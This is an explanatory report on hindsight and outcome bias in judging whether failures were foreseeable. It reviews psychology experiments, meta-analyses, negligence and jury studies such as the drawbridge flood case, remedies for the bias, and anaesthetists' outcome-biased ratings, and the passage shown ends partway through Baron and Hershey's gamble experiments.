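# Hindsight Bias in Judging Whether Missed Failures Were Foreseeable

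## What hindsight bias is and what "foreseeable" means

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. After almost every disaster, people ask how the reviewers could have missed the problem, and hindsight bias can affect how they answer. When a roof collapses and investigators trace the collapse to one failure mode (a specific way in which a design, plan or system can go wrong), the engineers and officials who approved the drawings look careless. Sometimes they were, but everyone who now judges them knows which of the many things on those drawings went wrong, which the reviewers did not know when they approved them.

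The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began the experimental study of the bias as a doctoral student in the 1970s. In a later chapter, *Hindsight bias*, he credits Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor as a strong influence. Wohlstetter had shown how people blamed the Navy commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack. Historians had long noticed this pattern, and Fischhoff contributed a task that could measure it and separate it from honest learning.

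### Fischhoff's experiments

For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. It mentioned some 12,000 brave Gurkha fighters on terrain that suited them, British commanders used to fighting on the plains, and officers who became cautious only after serious setbacks. The students then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes, with the total adding up to 100%.

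Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. One group, the foresight condition, read the passage alone. Each of the other four read it with an extra sentence that reported one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Only one of those sentences was true (the British won). In the run with English-speaking students, twenty to a group, the average answers were these:

| Outcome | Judged probability with no outcome report | Judged probability after a report that this outcome happened |
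|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

People gave every outcome in the table a higher probability when told it had happened, even when that was false. Fischhoff found the same effect with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, so the results in the table are at the high end. Only 2.1% of the students with an outcome report gave that outcome a probability of 100%, and the typical change was closer to a doubling of the odds.

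The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each statement in the passage was. Among Hebrew-speaking students, the line about officers learning caution scored 4.28 with no outcome report, 5.78 after a report of British victory and 4.11 after a report of Gurkha victory. This effect may matter more than the probabilities to anyone judging an old review, because an ambiguous line in a file starts to look like a warning once the reader knows what happened.

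This shift is not necessarily an error, because outcomes carry information. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four near-identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, that judge is right to put the chance of a Gurkha win above 50%. Two follow-up experiments addressed this defence by asking for the judgment of someone who did not know the outcome. In one, students who had read an outcome had to answer as they would have without knowing it. The gain was still 9.2 points, not significantly below the original 10.8. In the other, they had to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. The gain was 8.7 points. The second task resembles what an accident inquiry does when it asks what the reviewers should have seen.

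The Gurkha war passage is the best known in this literature, but it gave its weakest result under one of the most important instructions. When students in the follow-ups had to set the outcome aside, they showed almost no hindsight bias for three of the four outcomes. Only the probability they assigned to a stalemate with a peace settlement rose clearly, from 12.4% to 21.2%. Fischhoff saw no apparent reason for the weak result other than sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 students in a group.

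### What shifts, and why

Psychologists now separate three judgments that an outcome can distort. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field, attach a short phrase to each:

- Memory distortion ("I said it would happen"): people misremember their own earlier forecast.
- Inevitability ("it had to happen"): the event seems to have had no real alternative.
- Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"): people believe that they themselves saw it coming.

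Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated the memory component with President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Just before the trips, they asked people to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as whether Nixon would meet Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months afterward, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the things they believed had happened, and lower ones to the things that hadn't.

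People can show one component of hindsight bias without another. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, cite a study of Leipzig's bid for the Olympics in which people saw the result as both inevitable and unforeseeable. The third component is also narrow. People who rate the statement "I knew how this would turn out" are reporting a feeling about themselves, and no rating scale can show whether a competent reviewer could have found a particular flaw.

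Each component has its own leading explanation. For memory, it is that people update their knowledge when they learn a new fact. The fact strengthens whatever they already know that agrees with it, and the old estimate becomes hard to recover. Someone who guesses that a piano has 50 keys, and then learns that it has 88, may later recall having guessed 80. This looks like a side effect of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß and colleagues, 2023) found that people's memories of their estimates shifted even when they had learned the true values only for other objects in the same domain, and that their estimates for new objects improved at the same time. The old view is not always lost permanently. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) had people judge the same scenarios three times,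 and their probability judgments came back down when they were told to judge in foresight after being told to judge in hindsight.

Outcomes seem to look inevitable because people search for a causal story that leads to them, and a good story makes the outcome look necessary. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, describe a test by Yopchick and Kim. Participants read about a fictional battle, learned who had won, and estimated how likely that result would look to somebody who did not know it. The bias appeared when the text had mentioned the winners' better discipline, but not when it had mentioned only an irrelevant detail, such as the direction in which they marched. When the less disciplined side won, the bias reversed. Fischhoff compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which avoids the wrong turnings. An accident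 report usually tells a very good causal story, which readers need to prevent the next accident but which makes it harder for them to judge how things looked before this one.

The feeling of having foreseen an event depends a good deal on how easy the event is to explain, because people take that ease as a sign that it was easy to predict. In experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people who had to produce two explanations for what happened showed more hindsight bias than people who had to produce ten, apparently because producing ten is hard and people took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was less obvious. The effect vanished when the experimenters led people to blame the difficulty on something arbitrary, such as the lighting in the room. Clear pictures also increase the bias. In a study by Roese and colleagues, a computer animation of a road accident more than doubled it compared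 with text and a diagram, although that study measured how inevitable the accident seemed rather than how foreseeable.

Motives can also strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs suggest that bystanders, such as supporters of a losing politician, tend to claim they knew it all along, while people who had some control over a bad result tend to say they never could have seen it coming. After an industrial accident, outside critics would therefore tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, and the firm's own managers would tend to underestimate it. Blank and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains all the findings and that several processes probably produce the effect together.

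### How large the effect is

Hindsight bias is, on average, smaller than its reputation suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. It estimated that the bias might change the decisions of as few as 0% of people and at most 7–27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome information people received. On a panel of ten, 27% is two or three members.

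*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. Here d is the gap between the average answers of people who know the outcome and people who don't, divided by the spread of individual answers. The earlier correlation converts to a d of about 0.35, so the two analyses agree more closely than they seem to. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome rate it above the average rating of people who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* recently reported a similar figure, 0.36, for how far people's memory of their confidence before a task shifted towards their actual performance.

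Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions (such as the height of a tower) than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A disaster is a real event with a bad outcome, so the average effect of 0.39 may overstate the bias to expect in judgments about disasters. Also, 83 of the 95 studies were published, and relying on published studies tends to raise the average.

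Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reran the experiment in which people must set the outcome aside. The replication atlas of the open-science group FORRT lists this as a success, with 890 participants and an average d of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, reran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil, under a plan registered in advance, and found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight. Pooling all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12. The confidence interval they print, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided around that figure. A minus sign missing from the lower bound would explain this, and the interval would then include zero. The atlas also counts a third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, as a failure, but this is probably the same project, because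 the sentence the atlas quotes is almost identical to one in Seda and colleagues' abstract. The Brazilian result does not overturn decades of other studies, but it makes it unwise to assume that the bias will appear at full strength in any given group of judges.

Learning an outcome can also make it seem less foreseeable. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, had 46 younger and 45 older adults listen to 16 everyday scenarios, such as a dentist's appointment, and imagine themselves in each. The participants rated how foreseeable and how inevitable the ending was before and after hearing it. On a 100-point scale, foreseeability fell by 12.6 points after the ending and inevitability by 8.5. Participants' recalled expectations still showed the usual bias, moving 7.2 points towards what had happened. Both the foreseeability and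 inevitability ratings fell more after bad endings.

Groß and Bayen offer two explanations for the drop. One is that people protect themselves by saying "I didn't see that coming." The other, which seems at least as likely, is that participants had expected things to go well and the scenarios didn't explain why they went badly. Someone who was fairly sure of a happy ending and then heard an unhappy one should report having known less than they thought. The design also had no scenarios that people rated twice without hearing an ending, so some of the drop may come from rating the same thing again. The study still clearly shows that a bad outcome doesn't automatically look foreseeable. People need a causal explanation before it does, and investigators normally supply one.

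It is less clear what reduces the bias. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about it has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might work. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about having people explain how a different outcome could have happened. Physicians who gave a reason for each of several competing diagnoses still showed some bias, but less of it.

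Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias either. Roese and Vohs report that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, while the 2004 one, which defined expertise more narrowly, found no relation. They think expertise helps mainly in work that gives clear and frequent feedback, such as weather forecasting. *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, an exploratory study, found a significant bias in novices but not in professionals, and that raising awareness did help the novices. The study had 52 novices and 49 professionals across three conditions, so the result merits follow-up but is too tentative to justify trusting experts.

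### What "foreseeable" means

Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even when the decider had the same information. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found it again when 692 people rated medical decisions. It differs from hindsight bias, which is misjudging how likely the accident looked beforehand. Someone with outcome bias can get that probability right and still rate the decision lower because it ended badly.

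Neither term says when a failure really was foreseeable, though inquiries and negligence verdicts rely heavily on that word. The American Law Institute, in a passage that Roese and Vohs quote, concedes that people file claims only after harm has occurred, so courts judge foresight in hindsight. A usable definition has to specify what the everyday word leaves out: who could have foreseen the failure, from what information, in how much time, and with how many false alarms. In this report, a failure mode is foreseeable if a stated kind of reviewer, with the information and time then available, could have been expected to identify it and treat it as worth acting on.

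Suppose a town builds an indoor swimming pool. One pump circulates the water, and a smaller one, on a separate electrical circuit, feeds chlorine into the pipe. One morning the circulation pump trips, but the chlorine pump keeps dosing the still water. When staff restart the circulation, a surge of concentrated chlorine reaches the swimmers. Could the people who approved the design have foreseen this?

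A reviewer who was the town's architect, and who checks exits and floor drainage, probably would not have foreseen the failure. An engineer who services pools for a living might have asked within minutes what stops the dosing when the flow stops. People who say "nobody could have known" or "anybody would have known" don't specify which of these two reviewers they mean.

If the town did hire the pool engineer but sent only the plumbing drawings, the engineer would see two pumps on one pipe and nothing unusual. The separate circuits appear only on the wiring diagram, which the electrical contractor kept. The flaw would then be foreseeable only if the engineer's job included asking for that diagram. After the accident, investigators will see both documents together and find it hard to set aside what the comparison shows.

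Or suppose the engineer had both sheets, but in a 300-page package with one afternoon to read it. The failure might have been foreseeable with two weeks to read, but whether it was foreseeable in an afternoon depends on luck and on where the diagram sat in the pile. Later testimony about timing can also be unreliable. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel and colleagues in which people watched events unfold and rated the likely ending as they went. Afterwards they accurately recalled how their confidence had grown, but placed all of that growth too early. Similarly, a pool manager who became uneasy in March may sincerely remember being uneasy in January.

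False alarms are easy to forget, because after an accident nobody counts the warnings that would have come to nothing. Suppose the design contains 200 combinations of parts that could conceivably interact badly, and only this one does. A very suspicious engineer might identify 90% of real flaws without being told they exist (the catch rate) and wrongly flag 20% of harmless items (the false alarm rate). That engineer will most likely report the chlorine problem along with about 40 harmless ones that look much like it on paper. At a false alarm rate of 2%, there would be only about four harmless ones. If each flag takes a day to check, the town faces about forty days of work in the first case and about a week in the second. For a flaw that could injure swimmers, forty days may well be worth spending, and a town that refused would have to justify its decision. But an engineer who wrote only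 that "the pumps may present risks" would look prescient after the accident, even though the warning gave the town nothing it could act on.

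## The drawbridge experiment: the same precaution judged before and after a flood

Courts in negligence cases must judge whether someone took reasonable care, given what that person knew or should have known before the harm. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people can do this. They asked one group of students whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told others that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent not to pay for the precaution.

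The students had to apply a rule that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 and that lawyers often cite as a definition of reasonable care. It compares the cost or burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

or in words, if the precaution costs less than the average loss it would prevent. In the experiment the precaution cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000. The precaution was therefore worth its price if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%, because 10% of $1,000,000 is $100,000. With both dollar amounts settled, the verdict depends entirely on P, which is the number that hindsight bias tends to raise.

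### The hearing and the trial

The 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, watched slides and listened to a half-hour tape about Duluth, which had just built a drawbridge. The city employed an operator during the shipping season and had to decide whether to keep one through the winter, when the river usually froze. If ice, debris or a loose boat lodged under the bridge, the water could back up and flood the land upstream. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge.

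In the foresight condition, 25 students listened to a planning committee's hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other 51 listened to a civil trial, in which the city had decided against an operator. In the bridge's first winter, an unexpected thaw filled the river with ice and a barge broke loose. The barge and the ice dammed the river at the bridge, the water flooded a bakery, and the bakery's owner sued. The same actors played the matching parts in both versions, and the same six witnesses gave practically the same testimony.

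That testimony included reasons to expect a flood and reasons to doubt one. A meteorologist said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. An engineer from the city's disaster commission produced a memo explaining how trapped ice or debris could cause a flood and advising the city to consider a winter operator. The commission's chairman attacked the engineer as overzealous. One dock inspector had not seen a boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector thought it had happened four or five times in 40 years, but couldn't recall any specific occasion.

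The judge told the jurors to estimate the probability of a flood from the information available when the city made its decision. They had to find the city liable if their estimate was above 10% a year and clear it if the estimate was below 10%. The committee members used the same threshold to decide whether to hire the operator.

Six of the 25 committee members (24%) would have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%), who had nearly the same evidence, found the city liable for not hiring one. The jurors don't seem to have been simply hostile to the city, because those who heard the standard trial rated the city's lawyer higher on performance than the committee members rated the official who made the same arguments.

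All 76 students had the engineer's memo, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would discover the hazard themselves. It measured how seriously they took a hazard that the memo had already pointed out, alongside car accidents and boat collisions. After a flood, a lawyer can use such a memo to prove that the city knew a flood was possible. But whether the flood was foreseeable also depends on whether the risk seemed worth acting on, and 19 of the 25 people who read the memo without knowing about the flood decided that the precaution wasn't worth $100,000 a year.

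### How far to trust the result

With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be from about 10 to 55 percentage points. The participants were students who decided alone, while juries deliberate. Kamin and Rachlinski answer that most civil cases settle before trial, so individual lawyers and clients do much of the judging. They also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove the case, and concede that this may have enlarged the effect.

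People may approach a trial, unlike a hearing, looking for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the jurors gave significantly higher probabilities of a flood as well as harsher verdicts, which suggests that blame was not the whole explanation. But the probabilities are not very good evidence. Fourteen students answered 5% and eleven answered 15%, as if many had first decided whether the probability was above or below 10% and then picked a number to match. Average estimates did not differ significantly between foresight and hindsight, either among those who ruled against the city (15.9% in foresight and 17.8% in hindsight) or among those who ruled for it (7.0% and 6.5%).

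Those four averages imply overall means of about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. This small shift crosses the 10% threshold, which helps explain why the share of verdicts against the city more than doubled. If the operator had cost $300,000 a year, the threshold would have been 30% and the same shift might have changed few verdicts. The jump from 24% to 57% is the effect in a close case, not a general measure of how much hindsight matters.

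The foresight group may also have been the one that was wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate the chance of things that haven't happened yet. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, notes that researchers had not tested whether people's estimates are more accurate before an event or after it. The river is fictional, so there is no true flood rate to check the estimates against. Its record gives the committee some support, since five dangerous years in 60 is 8.3%, below the threshold even if every one of those years had brought a flood. But the record predates the bridge, which created a new way for the river to flood, so a student who answered 15% in foresight was not being unreasonable.

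### When an accident is evidence about the risk

A flood in the first winter is real evidence about the risk, like another Gurkha victory in Fischhoff's example, so people who raise their estimate may be reasoning well. Lempert (1999) makes this argument about rare accidents in general in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*. He gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where estimates of the danger of launching in cold weather were probably far more accurate after the explosion than before.

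Suppose that before the first winter the city thinks the river is equally likely to be a quiet one, with a 2% chance of a flood each year, or a dangerous one, with a 20% chance. Its best estimate is the average, 11%. Then the river floods in the first year. A flood is ten times as likely on the dangerous river as on the quiet one, so the odds move from 1:1 to 10:1 in favour of the dangerous river. The new estimate is

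(10/11 × 20%) + (1/11 × 2%) ≈ 18%

This is a correct use of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, so someone who moves from 11% to 18% has not shown bias.

But the 18% is an estimate of how dangerous the river was. The city's best possible estimate in the autumn is still 11%, because the flood hadn't happened yet. This difference can decide a case. If the starting odds are 60:40 in favour of the quiet river, the estimate before the winter is 9.2%, and under Hand's rule the city is right not to hire the operator. After a flood the estimate rises to about 17.7%, so the city should hire an operator for the next winter, but it wasn't negligent in the last one. Jurors who apply the 17.7% to the earlier decision are blaming the city for not using information it could get only from the flood.

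The philosopher Brian Hedden takes the objection further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), arguing that an outcome can also be evidence about what the earlier information supported. Jurors who read the file and arrive at 8% can't be certain they read it correctly, and the flood is a reason to think that if they made a mistake, they probably guessed too low. Sanchirico had defended similar reasoning in *Finding Error* (2003), in which people use an outcome to correct their own estimate and then use the corrected estimate to judge what someone else's would have been.

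Hedden's argument is sound, but how much it helps the bakery depends on whether the danger was visible in the file. If the barge jammed because of an unsurveyed rock shelf, the flood gives jurors no reason to think that the city misread its documents. If the barge jammed exactly as the memo described, they have some reason to reread the memo, though it still gives no probability. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, replies to Hedden that the psychologists in question had often already recognised these principles. Fischhoff, for example, had asked people to answer as someone who did not know the outcome would, and the bias remained.

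*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that bad outcomes can also be evidence of bad decisions. Lempert adds that if courts judge a company strictly by what it knew, the company has a reason to avoid learning about risks. A city shouldn't escape blame just because it never asked an engineer how its bridge might cause a flood. But courts can also be too strict. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) show in a theoretical model that auditors who expect judges to have hindsight bias will probably spend more effort on checking than they should.

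### Jurors, judges and a derailed train

Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, ran a similar experiment with people eligible for jury service. Participants watched a video about a railroad that safety regulators had ordered to stop running trains on a hazardous section of track. A third heard nothing of an accident and decided whether the railroad should have to obey the order. The rest learned that a train had since derailed and spilled detergent into a river, and they decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages. Courts add these to ordinary compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct.

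*What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) reports that 33% of the 102 people in the foresight condition decided against the railroad, compared with 67% of the 175 in the hindsight condition. The average estimate of the probability of a serious accident rose from 34% to 59%. Some participants read that the accident had caused $240,000 of damage and others that it had caused $24 million, but this made no difference to any measure. Participants punished the railroad about equally often in the two cases (66% and 68%). By Hand's rule, the amount should have mattered a great deal, because repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million. That is less than the expected loss from even a 10% chance of $24 million in damage, but more than the entire smaller loss. Participants may have thought that the railroad should have expected a worse accident than the one that happened.

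The study has serious flaws, which Lempert identified after Hastie supplied the original materials. The two groups received different facts. People in the foresight condition read that derailments usually did little damage and that many trains of a hundred or so cars carried only one tank of detergent. People in the hindsight condition did not read this, but they did learn that the railroad had already been found negligent. They might reasonably have seen more danger in the track even without hindsight bias.

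The headline figures also combine two sets of people. The researchers had asked half the participants to answer as jurors and the other half to give their opinion as citizens. Lempert obtained the separate results, along with those for a group of state court judges who had considered the same case:

| Group | Against the railroad, foresight | Against the railroad, hindsight | Estimated chance of a serious accident, foresight | Estimated chance, hindsight |
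|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering as jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| People answering as citizens | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges are much less prone to hindsight bias than jurors and recommended giving them more authority over punitive damages. The table gives this only weak support. The judges' verdicts changed less than those of people answering as jurors, and with 47 judges in each condition the change was not statistically significant. But the judges' estimates of the danger rose by a statistically significant 16 percentage points, close to the 19 points for people answering as jurors. The judges were less willing to punish the railroad both before and after the accident. Hastie and Viscusi attribute this to the judges' experience on the bench. Lempert suspects it reflects the sample, because the judges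 had signed up for a course in law and economics, which may attract judges who are friendlier to business.

Hastie and Viscusi (2002) stood by their results in their reply, *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*. They argued that any problem with the wording affected judges and jurors alike, so it could not explain the difference between them. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but the unequal facts could still have inflated the effect in both groups. Exxon, which was facing a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, had helped to pay for the research. Lempert vouches for Hastie's integrity and bases the critique on the design, and the design is reason enough to treat the doubling from 33% to 67% with caution.

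In an experiment published in 2016, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case, randomly assigning them to read it with or without the outcome. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises the experiment. The judges were fairly junior, with an average age of 31 and one to eight years of trial experience. Those who knew the outcome rated the harm as significantly more foreseeable and found negligence more often. A statistical analysis indicated that the difference in perceived foreseeability accounted for the difference in verdicts. Legal training evidently didn't protect these judges from hindsight bias, although more experienced judges might do better.

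The German judges also rated how foreseeable it was that some kind of harm would occur, and knowing the outcome made no significant difference to these ratings. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the question was too vague, and that the judges who knew the outcome were thinking of that particular harm while the others had to guess. Still, the result fits a common pattern after accidents, in which people disagree about whether anyone should have expected what happened, though few would have denied beforehand that something might go wrong.

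Peters describes a Michigan case in which a psychiatric patient was firing a shotgun at an aunt's house and fatally shot his mother when she tried to stop him. Her estate sued his psychiatrist. The court held that she was a foreseeable victim, even though the only sign that he might be a danger to her was an emergency room note from two years earlier that he "keeps threatening his mother for money." Susan and Gary LaBine suggested that hindsight may have influenced the ruling, and they tested the idea with written cases about potentially violent patients. Readers who were told that a patient had become violent rated the violence as more foreseeable than readers who were told that the patient had harmed nobody or were told nothing about the outcome.

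Peters still warns against reforming the courts based on such experiments. Real jurors hear much more evidence, know that their decision matters and have to discuss it with each other. Defence lawyers can also work hard to recreate the situation before the accident. Other tendencies, such as jurors' suspicion of people who sue, may favour defendants and offset some of the bias. Hastie and Viscusi doubt that discussion helps much, citing research which found that groups usually keep the strong biases of their members. None of these experiments measured the combined effect of all these influences, which is what matters to a company worried about unfair verdicts.

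### Which remedies worked

Kamin and Rachlinski tested the simplest remedy, a warning about hindsight, on half of their jurors. The judge told these jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine that there had been no flood, and to consider the waste of paying someone to sit in a booth all winter. Of the 25 jurors who heard this, 56% found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of the 26 who did not. The warning had no apparent benefit, though a sample this small could have missed a modest one.

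Other researchers had already found that urging people to try harder, or paying them for unbiased answers, did not work. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the successful experiments had required people to give reasons why the outcome might have been different, or to list the facts in favour of each possible outcome. Their own jurors could agree with the instruction without doing either. They suggest a verdict form that would make jurors write out the alternatives, but they did not test it.

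In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2022) compared several remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total. In the main scenario, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the money meant for flood barriers on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Participants judged how likely the flood had been, how negligent the farmer was and how much she was to blame. The table gives the difference between judgments of the two endings as d, the measure Guilbault and colleagues used.

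| What participants had besides the ending | Chance of a flood | Negligence | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Their own estimate, made before they knew the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| A description of the other possible ending | not significant | not significant | 0.48 |
| An expert's statement that the chance had been 5% | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 |

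Making an estimate beforehand helped little. People who had given a number still changed their minds when they learned of the deaths. The expert's figure and the second ending helped much more, and both still helped when Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those from a second scenario, about a driver speeding through a junction. In the combined results, people's own earlier estimates did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on their ratings of the chance of harm, negligence or blame.

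Kneer and Skoczeń also tested whether participants were making a mistake by their own standards. They showed 84 people both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each, and about four in five gave the two farmers practically the same probabilities. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as evidence that the difference between separate groups is a bias, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because people updating rationally would do the same. If two farms face the same danger and only one floods, each outcome is as informative about one farm as about the other.

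The second ending is better evidence of a distortion. Readers who know that there was a flood learn almost nothing about the river from a description of a season without one, so it should barely affect a careful estimate. Yet after people read the second ending, the difference in perceived probability between the groups was no longer significant. Some of this change may have come from the group who knew that the farm had stayed dry. They now also read about the deaths a flood would have caused, which could have raised their estimates. Rational updating can't easily explain a change in either group. The remedy may have worked here and failed in Kamin and Rachlinski's trial because these participants were given the alternative and did not have to invent it.

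An expert's figure works well if a reliable one exists. Lempert had predicted this, using the example of a vaccine that doctors have given 20 million times, with one serious reaction in every 50,000 doses. A jury that knows this rate has little reason to revise it after one more injury. A new drawbridge has no such record, and an expert who estimates its risk after the flood may be as biased as the jurors. Oeberst and Goeckenjan therefore suggest a form of blind review, in which expert witnesses get only the information that the defendant had at the time, though this would not work for accidents that everyone has heard about. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiment, however, more than half the participants who had the expert's clear figure of 5% still gave a higher one.

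Correcting the probability also doesn't remove all of the harshness. Even when participants had the expert's figure, they wanted to punish the farmer more after the deaths, and about half of those who saw both endings side by side thought the two farmers deserved different punishments. Kneer (2022) found that people's ordinary idea of a "reasonable" action, a term central to negligence law, also depends partly on how the action turned out. A juror can therefore apply that idea consistently and still depart from the legal standard.

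Splitting a trial into stages helps by delaying when jurors learn what happened. Peters cites a study of mock trials in which defendants won more often when jurors decided liability before hearing about the damage, although plaintiffs who won received more money. But in Germany, according to Oeberst and Goeckenjan, constitutional rules prevent anyone from withholding this information from the judge. And even jurors who have not heard about the damage can guess that there was an accident, because otherwise nobody would be suing.

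## Anaesthetists judging the same care after different outcomes

Doctors who review a colleague's case, like jurors, usually know that something went wrong. The severity of the harm shouldn't change their judgment of the care, because the colleague acted before anyone knew how bad the harm would be. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested whether severity does change reviewers' judgments in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*.

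The researchers started with 21 real cases in which a patient suffered a temporary or permanent injury under anaesthesia. For each case they wrote a twin that was identical except for the outcome. If the real injury was temporary, the injury in the twin was permanent, and vice versa. They divided the originals and twins at random into two sets and assigned them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

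Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. Ratings were significantly lower when the harm was more severe in 15 of the 21 cases.

The ratings moved about equally in both directions. If the anaesthetists had been judging only the care, changing the outcome would not have changed their ratings, even though permanent injuries may well follow bad care more often than temporary ones do.

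This design nearly isolates outcome bias. All the reviewers knew that the patient had come to harm and read the same account of what the anaesthetist had done. If a dose was reasonable for a patient whose nerve injury healed in a month, it was also reasonable for an identical patient whose injury never healed.

The isolation isn't perfect, though. Reviewers who read about a permanent injury may also decide that the injury had been likely, which would be hindsight bias. Or they may suspect that the file is incomplete, for instance that the patient went without oxygen for longer than anyone wrote down.

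### Judging a gamble when the odds are known

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had already dealt with both problems in the experiments that began research on outcome bias. They gave 20 students a list of medical decisions to rate. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another, elsewhere on the list, the man dies.

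The students rated the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A rating of 1 meant that the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, and 0 meant that the two were equally good. The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The risk of death was 8% in both versions, so a higher estimate of the risk should not explain the lower average.

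When Aiyer and colleagues repeated this case with separate groups for each ending, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. That gap is larger than in the original study, perhaps because Baron and Hershey's students saw both endings and many remembered their earlier answer.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can sometimes be fair evidence about a decision. A surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that a reviewer with a two-page summary does not. If the patient dies, the reviewer has some reason to suspect that the surgeon overlooked a warning sign that was not recorded. Decision-makers may also hide what they knew. A reviewer who knows only the outcome can reasonably start by guessing that a disaster followed from a bad decision.

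This defence fails when the reviewer has all the information the decider had, because the only additional fact is then the outcome, which the decider could not have used. Hedden's argument that an outcome can show jurors they misread the evidence is also weak here, because the file gives the risk as a number.

Medical cases always leave some doubt about what the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 9.3 when they learned that the gamble would have won, and at 15.1 when they learned that it would have lost.

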